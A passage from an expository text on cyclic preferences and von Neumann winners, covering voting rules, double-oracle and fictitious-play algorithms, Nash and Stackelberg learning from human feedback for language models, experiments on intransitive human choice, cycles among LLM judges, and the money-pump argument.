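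Gilbert (2017), in *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria*, reaches the same solution through a voting rule. The minmax rule rates each policy by the largest margin by which any other policy beats it, and selects the policy with the lowest rating. The lowest rating can be above 0 among deterministic policies, but it is always 0 when randomised policies are allowed, and the policies that achieve it are then exactly the von Neumann winners.

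Suppose three policies form a cycle in which π₁ beats π₂ by a margin of a, π₂ beats π₃ by b, and π₃ beats π₁ by c. The mixture gives each policy a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so π₁, π₂ and π₃ have probabilities proportional to b, c and a. Against π₁, for example, π₂ loses by a and π₃ wins by c, so the mixture's average margin is proportional to −ca + ac = 0.

Gilbert illustrates this with three dice. Die A has faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, B has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6, and C has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5. A beats B by 14/36, B beats C by 6/36, and C beats A by 6/36. The randomised policy that no policy beats therefore picks A with probability 3/13, B with 3/13 and C with 7/13. It picks C most often, even though C's only win is narrow, because C beats A, and A would be clearly better than B if C were rare.

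### Losing policies and copies

A von Neumann winner never includes a policy from outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every outsider. Suppose a mixture p includes an outsider. Let q be a von Neumann winner of the game in which both players choose only from the Smith set. Then q at least ties with every member of the Smith set and beats every outsider, so q beats p. Therefore, a policy that beats all the others is the only von Neumann winner. In the earlier example with π₄, which always produces outcome 3, π₄ gets probability 0 and the other three policies keep 1/3 each.

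Adding a copy of a policy doesn't change the outcome either. Under Copeland's rule, adding a copy of π₃ put π₂ first. But in the game, π₃ and its copy share a probability of 1/3 in any proportion, while π₁ and π₂ keep theirs. A new policy changes the result only if it beats the mixture. For example, "Always 7" beats all three policies in the cycle, so it would get all the probability.

If the draws are independent and returns can take only finitely many values, the mixture also never includes a policy that another policy stochastically dominates. Moving probability from the dominated policy to the dominating one would give a mixture that dominates the original and therefore beats it.

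### Origins in voting theory

Germain Kreweras proposed this kind of lottery for elections in 1965. Fishburn studied it in 1984 and called the results maximal lotteries. In an election, the players pick candidates, and φ(x, y) is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. If no candidate wins or ties every head-to-head majority vote, a maximal lottery draws a candidate at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other candidate or lottery has a positive average φ against it. Rivest and Shen proposed a voting system based on the same game in 2010.

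Dudík, Hofmann, Schapire and colleagues (2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. In their setting, a policy picks an option after seeing some information about the situation, and the learner observes only which of two options wins. With many policies, there may well be none that beats all the others, so they look for a randomised policy that beats or ties with every policy.

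### Infinitely many policies

An infinite set of policies may have no von Neumann winner. In the earlier set with one policy for each return below 1, every mixture loses to some policy that has a return slightly below 1, because almost all of the mixture's returns are lower.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues give three conditions under which a winner exists among policies with adjustable numerical parameters.

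- A small change in an action changes the probability of every set of next states only slightly.
- A small change in the parameters changes the policy's action only slightly in every state.
- The possible parameter values form a non-empty compact set, which for finitely many parameters means a closed and bounded one.

The first two conditions are forms of equicontinuity, which means that for a given tolerance, the same limit on the size of the change must work in every state. Together they make the probabilities of trajectories, and hence the margin, continuous functions of the parameters. Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is a randomised policy that no other policy beats.

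The argument also requires the trajectory preference to depend only on states, as the published version of the paper assumes. Without this assumption, the earlier example with a single dose is a counterexample. In that example, higher doses are better, except that a dose of exactly 1 is the worst. All three conditions hold, but any mixture of doses loses to a single dose close enough to 1.

The first continuity condition is stricter than it looks. Busa-Fekete and colleagues consider the conditions natural for problems with continuous states and actions, but their chemotherapy simulation violates the first one. For a patient with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, the full dose produces a tumour size of exactly 0.975 after one month if the patient survives. With a dose of 0.99, the probability of that exact size drops to 0. Adding normally distributed noise to the monthly changes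 would remove this jump. Without the noise, a von Neumann winner may still exist, but the proposition does not guarantee one.

### Best replies and the double oracle

Against a fixed opponent, every trajectory has a fixed score, so ordinary planning can find the best reply. Backward induction starts with the last decision, picks the action with the highest average score, and then uses those averages to make the decision before it.

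In an invented quiz, a contestant starts with a prize of 1 and can stop or answer a question. The contestant answers correctly with probability 0.6, which raises the prize to 2. The contestant can then stop or answer a second question, which raises the prize to 4 with probability 0.7. A wrong answer to either question reduces the prize to 0. The contestant's only aim is to win more than a rival who plays the same quiz independently.

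There are three deterministic policies, which answer no question, one question, or two if the first answer is correct.

- "One" beats "none" by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- "Two" reaches 4 with probability 0.42. "One" wins if it reaches 2 and "two" fails, which has probability 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348. So "two" beats "one" by 0.072.
- "None" beats "two" by 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16.

This is a cycle, although the average prizes are 1 for "none", 1.2 for "one" and 1.68 for "two".

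Gilbert and colleagues proposed a double-oracle method for such problems in 2015. It starts with a list of one policy. It then repeatedly solves the game restricted to the listed policies, finds a best reply to that solution among all policies, and adds the reply to the list. It stops when no reply has a positive margin.

| Round | Policies in the restricted game | Solution | Best reply | Margin of the reply |
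|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | one | 0.2 |
| 2 | none, one | one | two | 0.072 |
| 3 | none, one, two | a mixture of all three | no improvement | 0 |

In round 2, the opponent is "one", which ends with 2 or 0. Against it, prizes of 0, 1, 2 and 4 score −0.6, −0.2, 0.4 and 1. After a correct first answer, stopping scores 0.4 and continuing scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the best reply continues. At the start, stopping scores −0.2 and answering scores 0.6 × 0.52 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072. The best reply is therefore "two".

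The formula for three-policy cycles gives a final mixture of "none" with probability 1/6, "one" with probability 10/27 and "two" with probability 25/54. The contestant can get the same distribution of prizes by randomising at each step, choosing to answer the first question with probability 5/6 and, if that answer is correct, the second with probability 5/9.

In this example the method ends up listing every policy. In a large problem it can stop after finding only a small share of them, but Gilbert notes that it does not run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

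Gilbert and colleagues tested the method on a television quiz show. In *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, a contestant can answer up to 15 questions, and the prize roughly doubles with each one. Correct answers to the fifth and tenth questions each secure a guaranteed sum, and a wrong answer loses everything above the last sum secured. The contestant can use each of three forms of help once. They computed optimal policies under several SSB utilities, which score pairs of outcomes. Gilbert's thesis compares solutions for average winnings, the winning probability, a risk-averse criterion and the probability of reaching a threshold. It presents the solution for the winning probability both as a draw among policies and as a policy that randomises at each question.

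### When randomising makes the problem easier

*Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) had already shown that linear programming can find optimal choices once a table lists all the plans. But the number of plans grows very quickly. The two-month tumour example has 1,024 deterministic policies. With a third month, a policy chooses a dose after each of 42 histories, so there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion.

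Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, show that an optimal randomised plan can be found in polynomial time for skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utilities, a family that includes the margin. Finding the best deterministic plan for these utilities is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Gilbert and Spanjaard prove the hardness by translating logical formulas into decision trees.

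The randomised problem is easier because the probability of reaching each branch of the decision tree is enough to describe a randomised plan, so there is no need to list complete plans. At each decision, the probabilities of the branches add up to the probability of reaching that decision. At each chance event, the branches divide the probability of reaching that event in known proportions.

The best reply to the plan also needs only one number for each point in the tree. At the end of a trajectory, the number is that trajectory's margin against the plan. At a chance event it is the average over the branches, and at a decision it must be at least as high as the number for every branch. The plan is a von Neumann winner if some set of numbers meets all these conditions and the number at the start is at most 0. All the conditions are linear, and there are about as many as there are points in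 the tree, so linear programming solves them in polynomial time. A deterministic plan would also have to give each available action a probability of 0 or 1, which linear conditions cannot express.

However, some deterministic plan is always optimal when the scores have the form f(x)g(y) − f(y)g(x), known as weighted expected utility, and Gilbert finds such a plan in polynomial time. The winning probability has this form when there are only three ranked outcomes, as in the comparison of cautious and aggressive treatments.

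For Markov decision processes with numerical rewards, Gilbert's method for randomised policies is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time also depends on how large the rewards are. The policy may have to depend on the total reward so far, and larger rewards allow more possible totals.

### Learning without a model

The double-oracle method requires the transition probabilities and must store every policy in the final mixture. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) removed both requirements with a method based on fictitious play, in which a player always picks the best reply to the average of all previous choices.

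With Gilbert's three dice, suppose the player starts with B. A is then the best reply until the player has thrown it four times, followed by C for 13 rounds and then B again. The runs get longer and the choice never settles, but the overall frequencies approach 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. The best reply to the record has a margin of 7/54, or about 0.13, after three rounds and about 0.03 after 18.

The learning method only needs to record how often each final result has occurred, not which policies it has used, because these frequencies determine the score of every result. It then uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the total reward to expect after each action. Q-learning normally requires fixed rewards, but here the scores change after every run. Gilbert and colleagues solve this by making the estimates adjust much faster than the frequencies, so the scores barely change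 while the estimates adjust.

The recorded frequencies provably converge to those of an optimal policy. In a continuous approximation, the best reply's margin after n runs is roughly proportional to 1/n. The learner must also explore, so in some runs it acts completely at random and does not add the result to its record. Its actual behaviour, which includes those runs, is only close to optimal, and how close depends on how often it explores.

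The experiments used four problems: the dice, the television quiz, a grid with three final states in a preference cycle, and a car race. Each run lasted ten million steps, and the learner explored in 10 per cent of its episodes. In all four problems, the best reply's margin against the learner's actual results fell well below 0.1.

In the race, finishing is better than elimination, and a faster finish is better than a slower one. The experimenters compared the new method with ordinary Q-learning, which received a penalty for elimination and for each unit of time. The last column is the new method's winning probability, calculated from its reported shares of wins and ties.

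| Method | Eliminated | Average finishing time | New method's winning probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 41% | 5.29 | – |
| Q-learning, penalty 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 0.505 |
| Q-learning, penalty 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 0.57 |
| Q-learning, penalty 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 0.60 |

The new method's main practical advantage is that it needed no penalty. But it did only slightly better than Q-learning with a penalty of 10, and the experiment tested no smaller penalties. It also eliminated more drivers than Q-learning did with either of the higher penalties. If elimination meant a serious crash rather than a lost race, winning more often would be a poor reason to prefer the new method.

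### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues apply the same game to language models, with a trained preference model as the judge. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model gives each response a single score. In Nash learning, they instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In this game, each policy in an equilibrium is a von Neumann winner.

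Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can reflect a divided population better than a reward does. In the earlier example, each of the three types of people has a preference about only one pair of responses. If the types are almost equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of about 1/3. The policy with the highest reward gives the same response every time, either Response 1 or Response 2, and a tiny change in the population can change which one it gives.

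The argument is weaker when the types are not equally common. By the formula for three-policy cycles, each response's probability equals the share of people who are indifferent in every comparison that involves it. Suppose 90 per cent of people care only that Response 2 is better than Response 1, and the other types make up 5 per cent each. The equilibrium then gives Response 3 a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. Response 2 appears no more often than Response 1, even though most people prefer it to Response 1. The probabilities change smoothly with the population, as Munos and colleagues point out, but they are not proportional to how many people favour each response.

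In practice, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The penalty is τ × D(π), where D(π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's response probabilities differ from the reference. This makes the equilibrium unique but weakens its guarantee. For an equilibrium π* and any other policy π′,

S(π*, π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ × [D(π*) − D(π′)]

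The equilibrium can therefore lose to a policy that is further from the reference. Suppose there are two responses, everyone prefers the first, and the reference gives each with probability 1/2. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives the first response 99.3 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, it does so only 62 per cent of the time, and a policy that always gives the first response beats it with probability 0.69.

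Their algorithm, Nash-MD, compares the current policy's responses with those of a mixture of the current policy and the reference, then makes the winning responses more likely. Unlike in fictitious play, the current policy itself converges, so the algorithm doesn't need to store earlier versions of a large model. After T steps, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This guarantee is for a version that adjusts the probability of each response separately, which is impossible for a real language model because it has too many possible responses.

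In the experiment, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. A version of Nash-MD whose opponent was close to the current policy beat all 13 other models. It beat the RLHF model with probability 0.598 and a model trained only against itself with probability 0.592. They caution that the results don't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods depend on different learned models and they did not tune each method fully.

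Swamy and colleagues' training method is a form of self-play, because all the trajectories it compares come from the current policy. One policy can play both sides because the game is symmetric. More recent methods aim to make training more stable. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) lists several from 2025, including EGPO, for which the current policy provably converges, as it does with Nash-MD.

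### Objections to choosing at random

Once the draw has selected a policy, the mixture's advantage seems to disappear. If the draw selects π₁, π₃ still beats it with probability 5/9, and choosing π₁ at random does not make it better. Gilbert suspects that some decision-makers would refuse to use a randomised plan, and treats deterministic plans as a separate problem.

A defender can reply that the comparison concerns whole policies before they run, and that the random draw is part of the policy. This reply requires the decision-maker to commit to the policy in advance. In the invented quiz, the mixture stops after a correct first answer with probability 4/9. But if contestants compared only the two ways to continue from there, answering the second question would beat stopping with probability 0.7. The same kind of reversal occurs in the surgical example. Gilbert assumes that the decision-maker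 follows the original plan anyway. Deciding afresh at every step can instead lead to a plan that another plan stochastically dominates.

Randomising is also easier to accept in some settings than in others. A language model answers many people and usually samples its responses anyway. A doctor treating one patient would find it harder to justify choosing the treatment at random. Anyone who rejects randomisation can use the minmax rule among deterministic policies. In the quiz, this rule selects "one", which loses only to "two", with a winning probability of 0.464. With the dice, it selects A or C, each of which wins at least 5/12 of the time.

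The winner is guaranteed only a tie, but no policy can guarantee more, since every policy ties with itself. The mixture can still do better against weaker opponents. For example, the equal mixture of π₁, π₂ and π₃ beats π₄ with probability 13/18, or about 0.72. However, it gives up the chance to exploit a known opponent. Someone who knows that the rival policy is π₁ would do better to use π₃.

A guarantee against every opponent is harder to justify when there is no opponent. Unlike a contestant in a race, a patient does not compete with patients on other treatments, so the guarantee means only that no policy beats the chosen one. This is a reasonable requirement if winning comparisons is what makes a policy better, but it gives no independent reason to believe that. The cold remedy that kills one patient in 100 beats leaving the cold untreated with probability 0.99, so it is the only von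 Neumann winner when these are the two options.

Finally, there may be more than one winner. In the treatment example, "always A" beats "always B", and "always C" is incomparable with both, so every mixture of "always A" and "always C" is a von Neumann winner. Any two winners tie, because neither can beat the other, so the relation gives no reason to choose between them. But the patient may care a great deal about the choice between toxicity and tumour size. A penalty like the one in Nash learning produces a single policy, but that policy depends on the reference policy.

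### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues consider random responses undesirable in applications that need consistent and reliable output. They replace the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A Leader responds first, and a Follower sees that response and tries to give a better one.

Because the Follower reacts to the Leader's actual response, each response has a fixed score for the Leader, equal to the probability that it beats its strongest rival. The Leader maximises the average of these scores, so it gains nothing by randomising. If there is no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, both players have optimal deterministic policies.

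Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A.

| Response | Strongest rival | Winning probability against that rival | Probability in the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | A | 0.35 | 0.2 |
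| C | B | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The Leader always chooses A, because A loses least often to its strongest rival. The minmax rule also chooses A when limited to deterministic policies. The Follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B.

When the environment is random, the two rules can differ, because the Follower sees the outcome of the Leader's run as well as the policy that produced it. In the quiz, the minmax rule selects "one". But against a Follower who knows the Leader's prize before choosing a policy, "none" wins with probability 0.40, "one" with about 0.35 and "two" with about 0.33, so the Leader should answer no questions. Risky policies are less attractive here because a Leader who ends with a prize of 0 always loses to a Follower who keeps the starting prize.

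Pásztor and colleagues also use the Follower to offer users several responses. Suppose the three rankings are equally common, and a user prefers A to B and B to C. Two independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include A with probability about 56 per cent, and three draws with probability about 70 per cent. A Leader's response followed by one reply from the Follower includes A with probability about 67 per cent, and with a second reply the user always sees all three responses. But drawing from the Nash equilibrium without repeating a response gives the same 67 and 100 per cent. And if the Leader starts with A, the Follower replies with C, which most people prefer to A but this user likes least.

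The experiments used a preference model based on 11,826 human-rated dialogues to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. A single model played both roles and was instructed to improve the previous answer when it acted as the Follower. Each cell gives the preference model's average score for the response in that row.

| | Against the original model | Against an RLHF model | Against Nash-MD | Against the Leader |
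|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.734 | 0.613 | 0.503 | – |
| Follower | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.594 | 0.605 |

The Leader's first response was about as good as Nash-MD's, so the sequential game did not improve single responses here. The Follower did better, but it had an earlier response to work from and needed a second round of generation. Still, part of the gain comes from the training. When Nash-MD revised its own responses in the same way, the new version scored only 0.493 against the old one. The trained Follower scored 0.600 when it revised Nash-MD's responses.

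A larger test used a model with eight billion parameters and the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, which approximates human judgements. The win rate, adjusted for response length, was 8.8 per cent before training, 35.0 per cent for the Leader and 44.6 per cent for the Follower. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the original model scored 67.5 per cent, the Leader 71.7 per cent and the Follower only 61.9 per cent. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the Follower's longer input may have lowered its score, since the original model's accuracy also dropped, to 59.9 per cent, when it acted as the Follower.

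## Whether cycles occur in practice and whether they are irrational

The ranking rules and random draws of the last two sections matter only if cycles occur outside constructed examples. Researchers have looked for cycles in people's choices between gambles and, more recently, in the verdicts of language models used as judges. Noise can produce apparent cycles in both kinds of data.

### Why inconsistent choices are weak evidence

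In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people each of the ten possible pairs of five gambles 20 times. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this measure, some people had cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that someone can fail this test without ever having a cyclic preference. Their example is Condorcet's paradox with days instead of voters. An academic adviser meets a student three times a week and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B and C on Mondays; B, C and A on Wednesdays; and C, A and B on Fridays. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although she has a clear ranking every day.

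They propose a different test. If someone prefers A to B on 90 per cent of occasions and B to C on 90 per cent, both must be true on at least 80 per cent, so this person should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, anyone who has some ranking on every occasion must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies. Violations were no more common than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

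But *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that this test can be wrong in both directions. Suppose someone always ranks A above B above C, but errs in 10 per cent of choices between A and B, 10 per cent between B and C, and 30 per cent between A and C. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which violates the condition even though the ranking never changes. Now suppose someone has a cyclic preference a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are then all 2/3, which satisfies the condition even though the preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

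### Lotteries designed to cycle

In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used lotteries modelled on the cycles that the winning probability produces. This is one of their 11 sets of three lotteries.

| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

With independent draws, X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9, so the relation cycles in this set. Everyone agrees that £15 is better than £10, which means any cycle is among the lotteries, which stand in for policies, rather than among single outcomes. The experiment tested whether people's preferences also cycle.

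The participants were 100 students at the University of Warwick. They chose from each pair of lotteries twice, with other tasks in between, and could not say they were indifferent. At the end each student drew one question at random, played the lottery they had chosen in it, and received the prize in cash.

One of the 11 sets was a control of a more traditional kind, and only 6 per cent of the students' choice patterns in it were cyclic. The average for the other ten sets was 26.5 per cent, and the figure for the set above was 59 per cent. Every student had at least one cyclic pattern.

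However, most of these cycles were the reverse of the cycle that results from always choosing the more probable winner. The reverse cycle made up about 19 per cent of all patterns, and the cycle that follows the more probable winner about 7 per cent. In the set above, the reverse cycle means preferring a certain £10 to X, X to Z, and Z to a certain £10. In the first round, 59 students made these three choices, and nobody made the opposite three.

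Blavatskyy cites experiments in which people choosing between lotteries with equal averages tended to pick the one more likely to beat the other. Butler and Pogrebna avoided equal averages because people who are nearly indifferent may produce cycles by chance. Their results therefore don't rule out that people use this rule when the averages are equal.

### Separating preferences from errors

A person with a fixed ranking of three options can produce a cycle by mistake. If each choice is wrong with probability e, a cycle appears when only the choice between the best and the worst option is wrong, or when only that choice is right. The probability is

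e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If the error rate is the same for all three pairs, cycles appear 9 per cent of the time when that rate is 10 per cent, and at most 25 per cent of the time at any rate. The limit is higher if some pairs are harder than others. With error rates of 10 per cent for two of the pairs and 50 per cent for the choice between best and worst, cycles appear 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41 per cent of the time.

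Someone who draws one of the adviser's three rankings with equal probability for each choice makes a cycle in one direction with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and in the other with probability 1/27. The total, 1/3, is the highest probability of a cycle that changing rankings can produce without errors. Butler and Pogrebna give the limit as 8/27, which leaves out the second direction. An average of 26.5 per cent is below both figures, so it could come from noise.

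Repeated choices are better evidence, because a person who cycles by mistake is unlikely to make the same mistakes again. In the ten main sets, students repeated all three of their choices in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32 per cent) were cycles, a higher share than among all patterns. The students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, against 4.6 for the others.

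Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries in each set. If people merely switch between rankings, they can't put Y first more often than they choose Y over Z, because anyone who puts Y first also prefers it to Z. In the set above, students chose Y over Z 35.5 per cent of the time but ranked it first 48.5 per cent of the time. Switching between rankings cannot explain this difference, unless the ranking task changed how students saw the lotteries.

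*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) jointly estimates the share of people who have each of the eight possible preference patterns and a separate error rate for each pair. The model assumes that each person's true preferences stay the same throughout, so any change between the two rounds is an error. If the error rate for a question is e, a person answers it differently in the two rounds with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18 per cent of answers change, the error rate is 10 per cent.

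Birnbaum found convincing evidence of the reverse cycle in three of the 11 sets, with estimated shares of 51, 34 and 38 per cent, against an average of 18 per cent over all sets. The evidence for cycles in the direction of the winning probability was much weaker. It was strongest in a set where seven students made the choices that form such a cycle in both rounds, and nobody did so in the three sets with the strongest reverse cycles. He concluded that some people do have cyclic preferences, but that the most-probable-winner rule does not describe how people choose. Butler (2020) replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that the reanalysis generally supports the original findings and that the study took no position on the direction of the cycles.

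The model fits poorly for the set with the most cycles. If all changes were errors, about as many students should have switched to the reverse cycle in the second round as away from it, but 13 switched to it and 33 switched away. Ranking the lotteries between the two rounds may have made some students more consistent.

### A possible explanation and a replication

Regret theory can produce the reverse cycle because it gives large differences more than proportional weight. In Birnbaum's example, a prize of x pounds has value x^0.4, and each difference in value is raised to the power 1.3. Y then beats X, because X's one chance of giving £3 instead of £10 outweighs its two chances of giving £15 instead of £10. Z also beats Y, and X beats Z. But X beats Z only if prizes are compared by position, so that Z gives £27 only when X gives £15. With independent draws, Z beats X and the cycle disappears.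 The lotteries in the experiment were independent, so regret explains the cycle only if students still compared the prizes position by position.

In his 2021 study, Birnbaum made this kind of comparison natural by using one coloured marble to determine the prizes of both lotteries. He used four of the original sets, including the three with the most convincing cycles. Each of 24 students answered every question 60 times over 30 short sessions. He left out two students whose answers were close to random.

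Of the remaining 22, seven had statistically significant cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One student's choices matched the most-probable-winner rule throughout. Another began with mostly consistent rankings, then made the cyclic choices the rule predicts in every set for the last eight sessions. Overall, the estimated share of cycles in the rule's direction was 9 per cent, close to the 11 per cent in the original data for the same sets. But the share of reverse cycles fell from 33 to 5 per cent, and from 51 to 2 per cent in the set with X, Y and Z above.

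If regret had caused the original cycles, pairing the prizes should not have made them almost disappear. The studies also differed in other ways, including payment, since the first paid every student and the second paid only three, chosen at random. Together, they show that some individuals have cyclic preferences, but they don't establish a typical direction or frequency.

Other tests have produced mixed results. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured how strongly each participant felt regret and then designed choices for that person, but still found only a few cycles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times from two earlier experiments. People usually decide more slowly and make the most errors when they are close to indifferent, so a cycle caused by noise should usually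 include at least one slow choice.

In the first experiment, 54 per cent of the apparent cycles consisted only of fast choices, and in the second, 90 per cent did. If speed had nothing to do with cycles, the figure would be roughly one in eight, since about half of all choices counted as fast. Careless answers can also be fast, so this count alone is not decisive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues developed a stricter test that makes no assumption about the form of the noise, and still found many cycles. In the most common ones, people repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which returned them to the option they started with. These cycles come from how people trade money against probability and are not evidence that they choose the more probable winner.

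### Cycles among AI judges

Developers often compare language models by having another model judge pairs of their responses. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4's judgments are significantly non-transitive, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tried to reduce the problem with six prompt templates but had limited success. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its non-transitivity does not show how often current judges produce cycles.

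A judge's verdicts can cycle on a single question, where the judge prefers response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1. They can also cycle when averaged over many questions, so that model A beats model B, B beats C, and C beats A. Either kind of cycle can occur without the other. If the judge ranks the models without a cycle on each question but the rankings differ between questions, the averaged verdicts can still cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. If single responses cycle in opposite directions on different questions, the cycles can cancel out in the average.

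Sampling error can produce both kinds. If three responses are equally good and the judge answers at random, its verdicts form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. Repeating the same questions many times would reveal that the judge has no stable preference, but not that it is biased towards whichever response comes first. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle every time if the pairs are shown as (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). Showing each pair in both orders removes this cycle.

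The probability that a cycle among models arises by chance depends on whether the comparisons share questions. Suppose three models are equally good, and for each question a consistent judge is equally likely to rank them in any of the six possible orders. With many questions, the majority verdicts form a cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time, as in an election where every ranking is equally common. If each pair is tested on different questions, the figure rises to 25 per cent. With 400 questions, the standard error of a winning probability near one half is 0.025, so if each model beat the next with an estimated probability of 0.53, the results would be weak evidence of a real cycle.

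Cycles may also not affect which model is best. In the Nash-MD and Stackelberg experiments, one model beat every other model it was compared with.

*ELSPR* proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges. This makes sense if those preferences are errors, but cycles can also arise without error when a judge weighs several criteria or when the data combines several people's opinions. Removing these cycles would hide real disagreement.

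### Cycles among game-playing agents

When two agents play a game against each other, both policies act in the same run, so there are no separate trajectories to compare, and the rules of the game decide who wins. If one agent always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, each beats one of the others every time. The limit of 0.618 on the smallest win probability in a cycle of three doesn't apply here, because it assumes independent runs and a single ranking of outcomes. Pásztor and colleagues cite Bertrand et al. (2023) as evidence of cycles in strategic games.

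A biased judge cannot cause these cycles between policies, but playing too few games can make them appear. If 100 agents are equally strong and each pair plays a separate series of games, about 40,000 of the 161,700 sets of three would appear to be cycles, leaving ties aside. Anyone who finds a cycle by searching a large table of results should therefore test it with new games. If each agent in the cycle really beats the next 55 per cent of the time, 1,000 games per pair would put each observed win rate about three standard errors above one half.

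### The money pump

The main argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that a series of trades can lead someone who has them to a certain loss. Suppose the nine outcomes of the earlier cycle are prizes of £1 million to £9 million, and a person with these preferences owns the right to one run of π₁. Since π₃ beats π₁, she pays £1 to exchange π₁ for π₃. She then pays £1 to exchange π₃ for π₂, which beats π₃, and another £1 to exchange π₂ for π₁, so she has π₁ again and £3 less.

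She now has her original policy and £3 less. The fees are too small to change the order of any two different prizes, so every trade gave her a policy that beats the previous one with probability 5/9. Yet her original position beats her final one with probability 2/3, because it gives the higher return in three of the nine pairs of outcomes, as before, and also in the three that used to be ties. She would be worse off by her own standard, by expected return and by stochastic dominance.

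A common reply is that she can avoid the cycle by looking ahead. Suppose she knows about all three offers in advance, and the offers stop as soon as she refuses one. If she held π₂, she would accept the last trade and end up with π₁. So when she holds π₃, accepting the next offer means giving up π₃ and paying two more fees to end up with π₁. She refuses, because π₃ beats π₁. She therefore makes only the first trade and pays £1 for a policy that beats the one she had.

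Foresight no longer helps if refusing an offer doesn't stop the next one. Suppose she knows there will be exactly three offers, each for the policy that beats whatever she holds at the time. She will accept the last offer in any case. If she holds π₃ at the second offer, she will end with π₁ if she accepts and π₂ if she refuses. She accepts, because π₁ beats π₂. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads through all three trades back to π₁, while refusing leads to π₃ and then π₂. She accepts again, because π₁ beats π₂, and pays £3 in total to end up with the policy she started with.

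She could avoid this loss by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it. Refusing every offer leaves her with π₁ and no fees, which is clearly better than π₁ minus £3. But her preferences don't determine which plan she should follow, because one trade beats no trades, two trades beat one, and no trades beat two. A von Neumann winner assigns equal probability to these three plans and zero probability to making all three trades. To keep to any of these plans, she would have to refuse an offer that she would prefer to accept when it comes.

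### Whether a preference between two options must guide trades

Defenders of cyclic preferences, including Fishburn and the regret theorists, deny that a preference between two options must guide a series of trades. A person may prefer C to A when those are the only options and still choose A when B is also available. Regret gives her a reason to do this, because adding B changes what she could have had instead.

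One can test this with Butler and Pogrebna's investment example. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B always yields $3 million. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. All three return $3 million on average.

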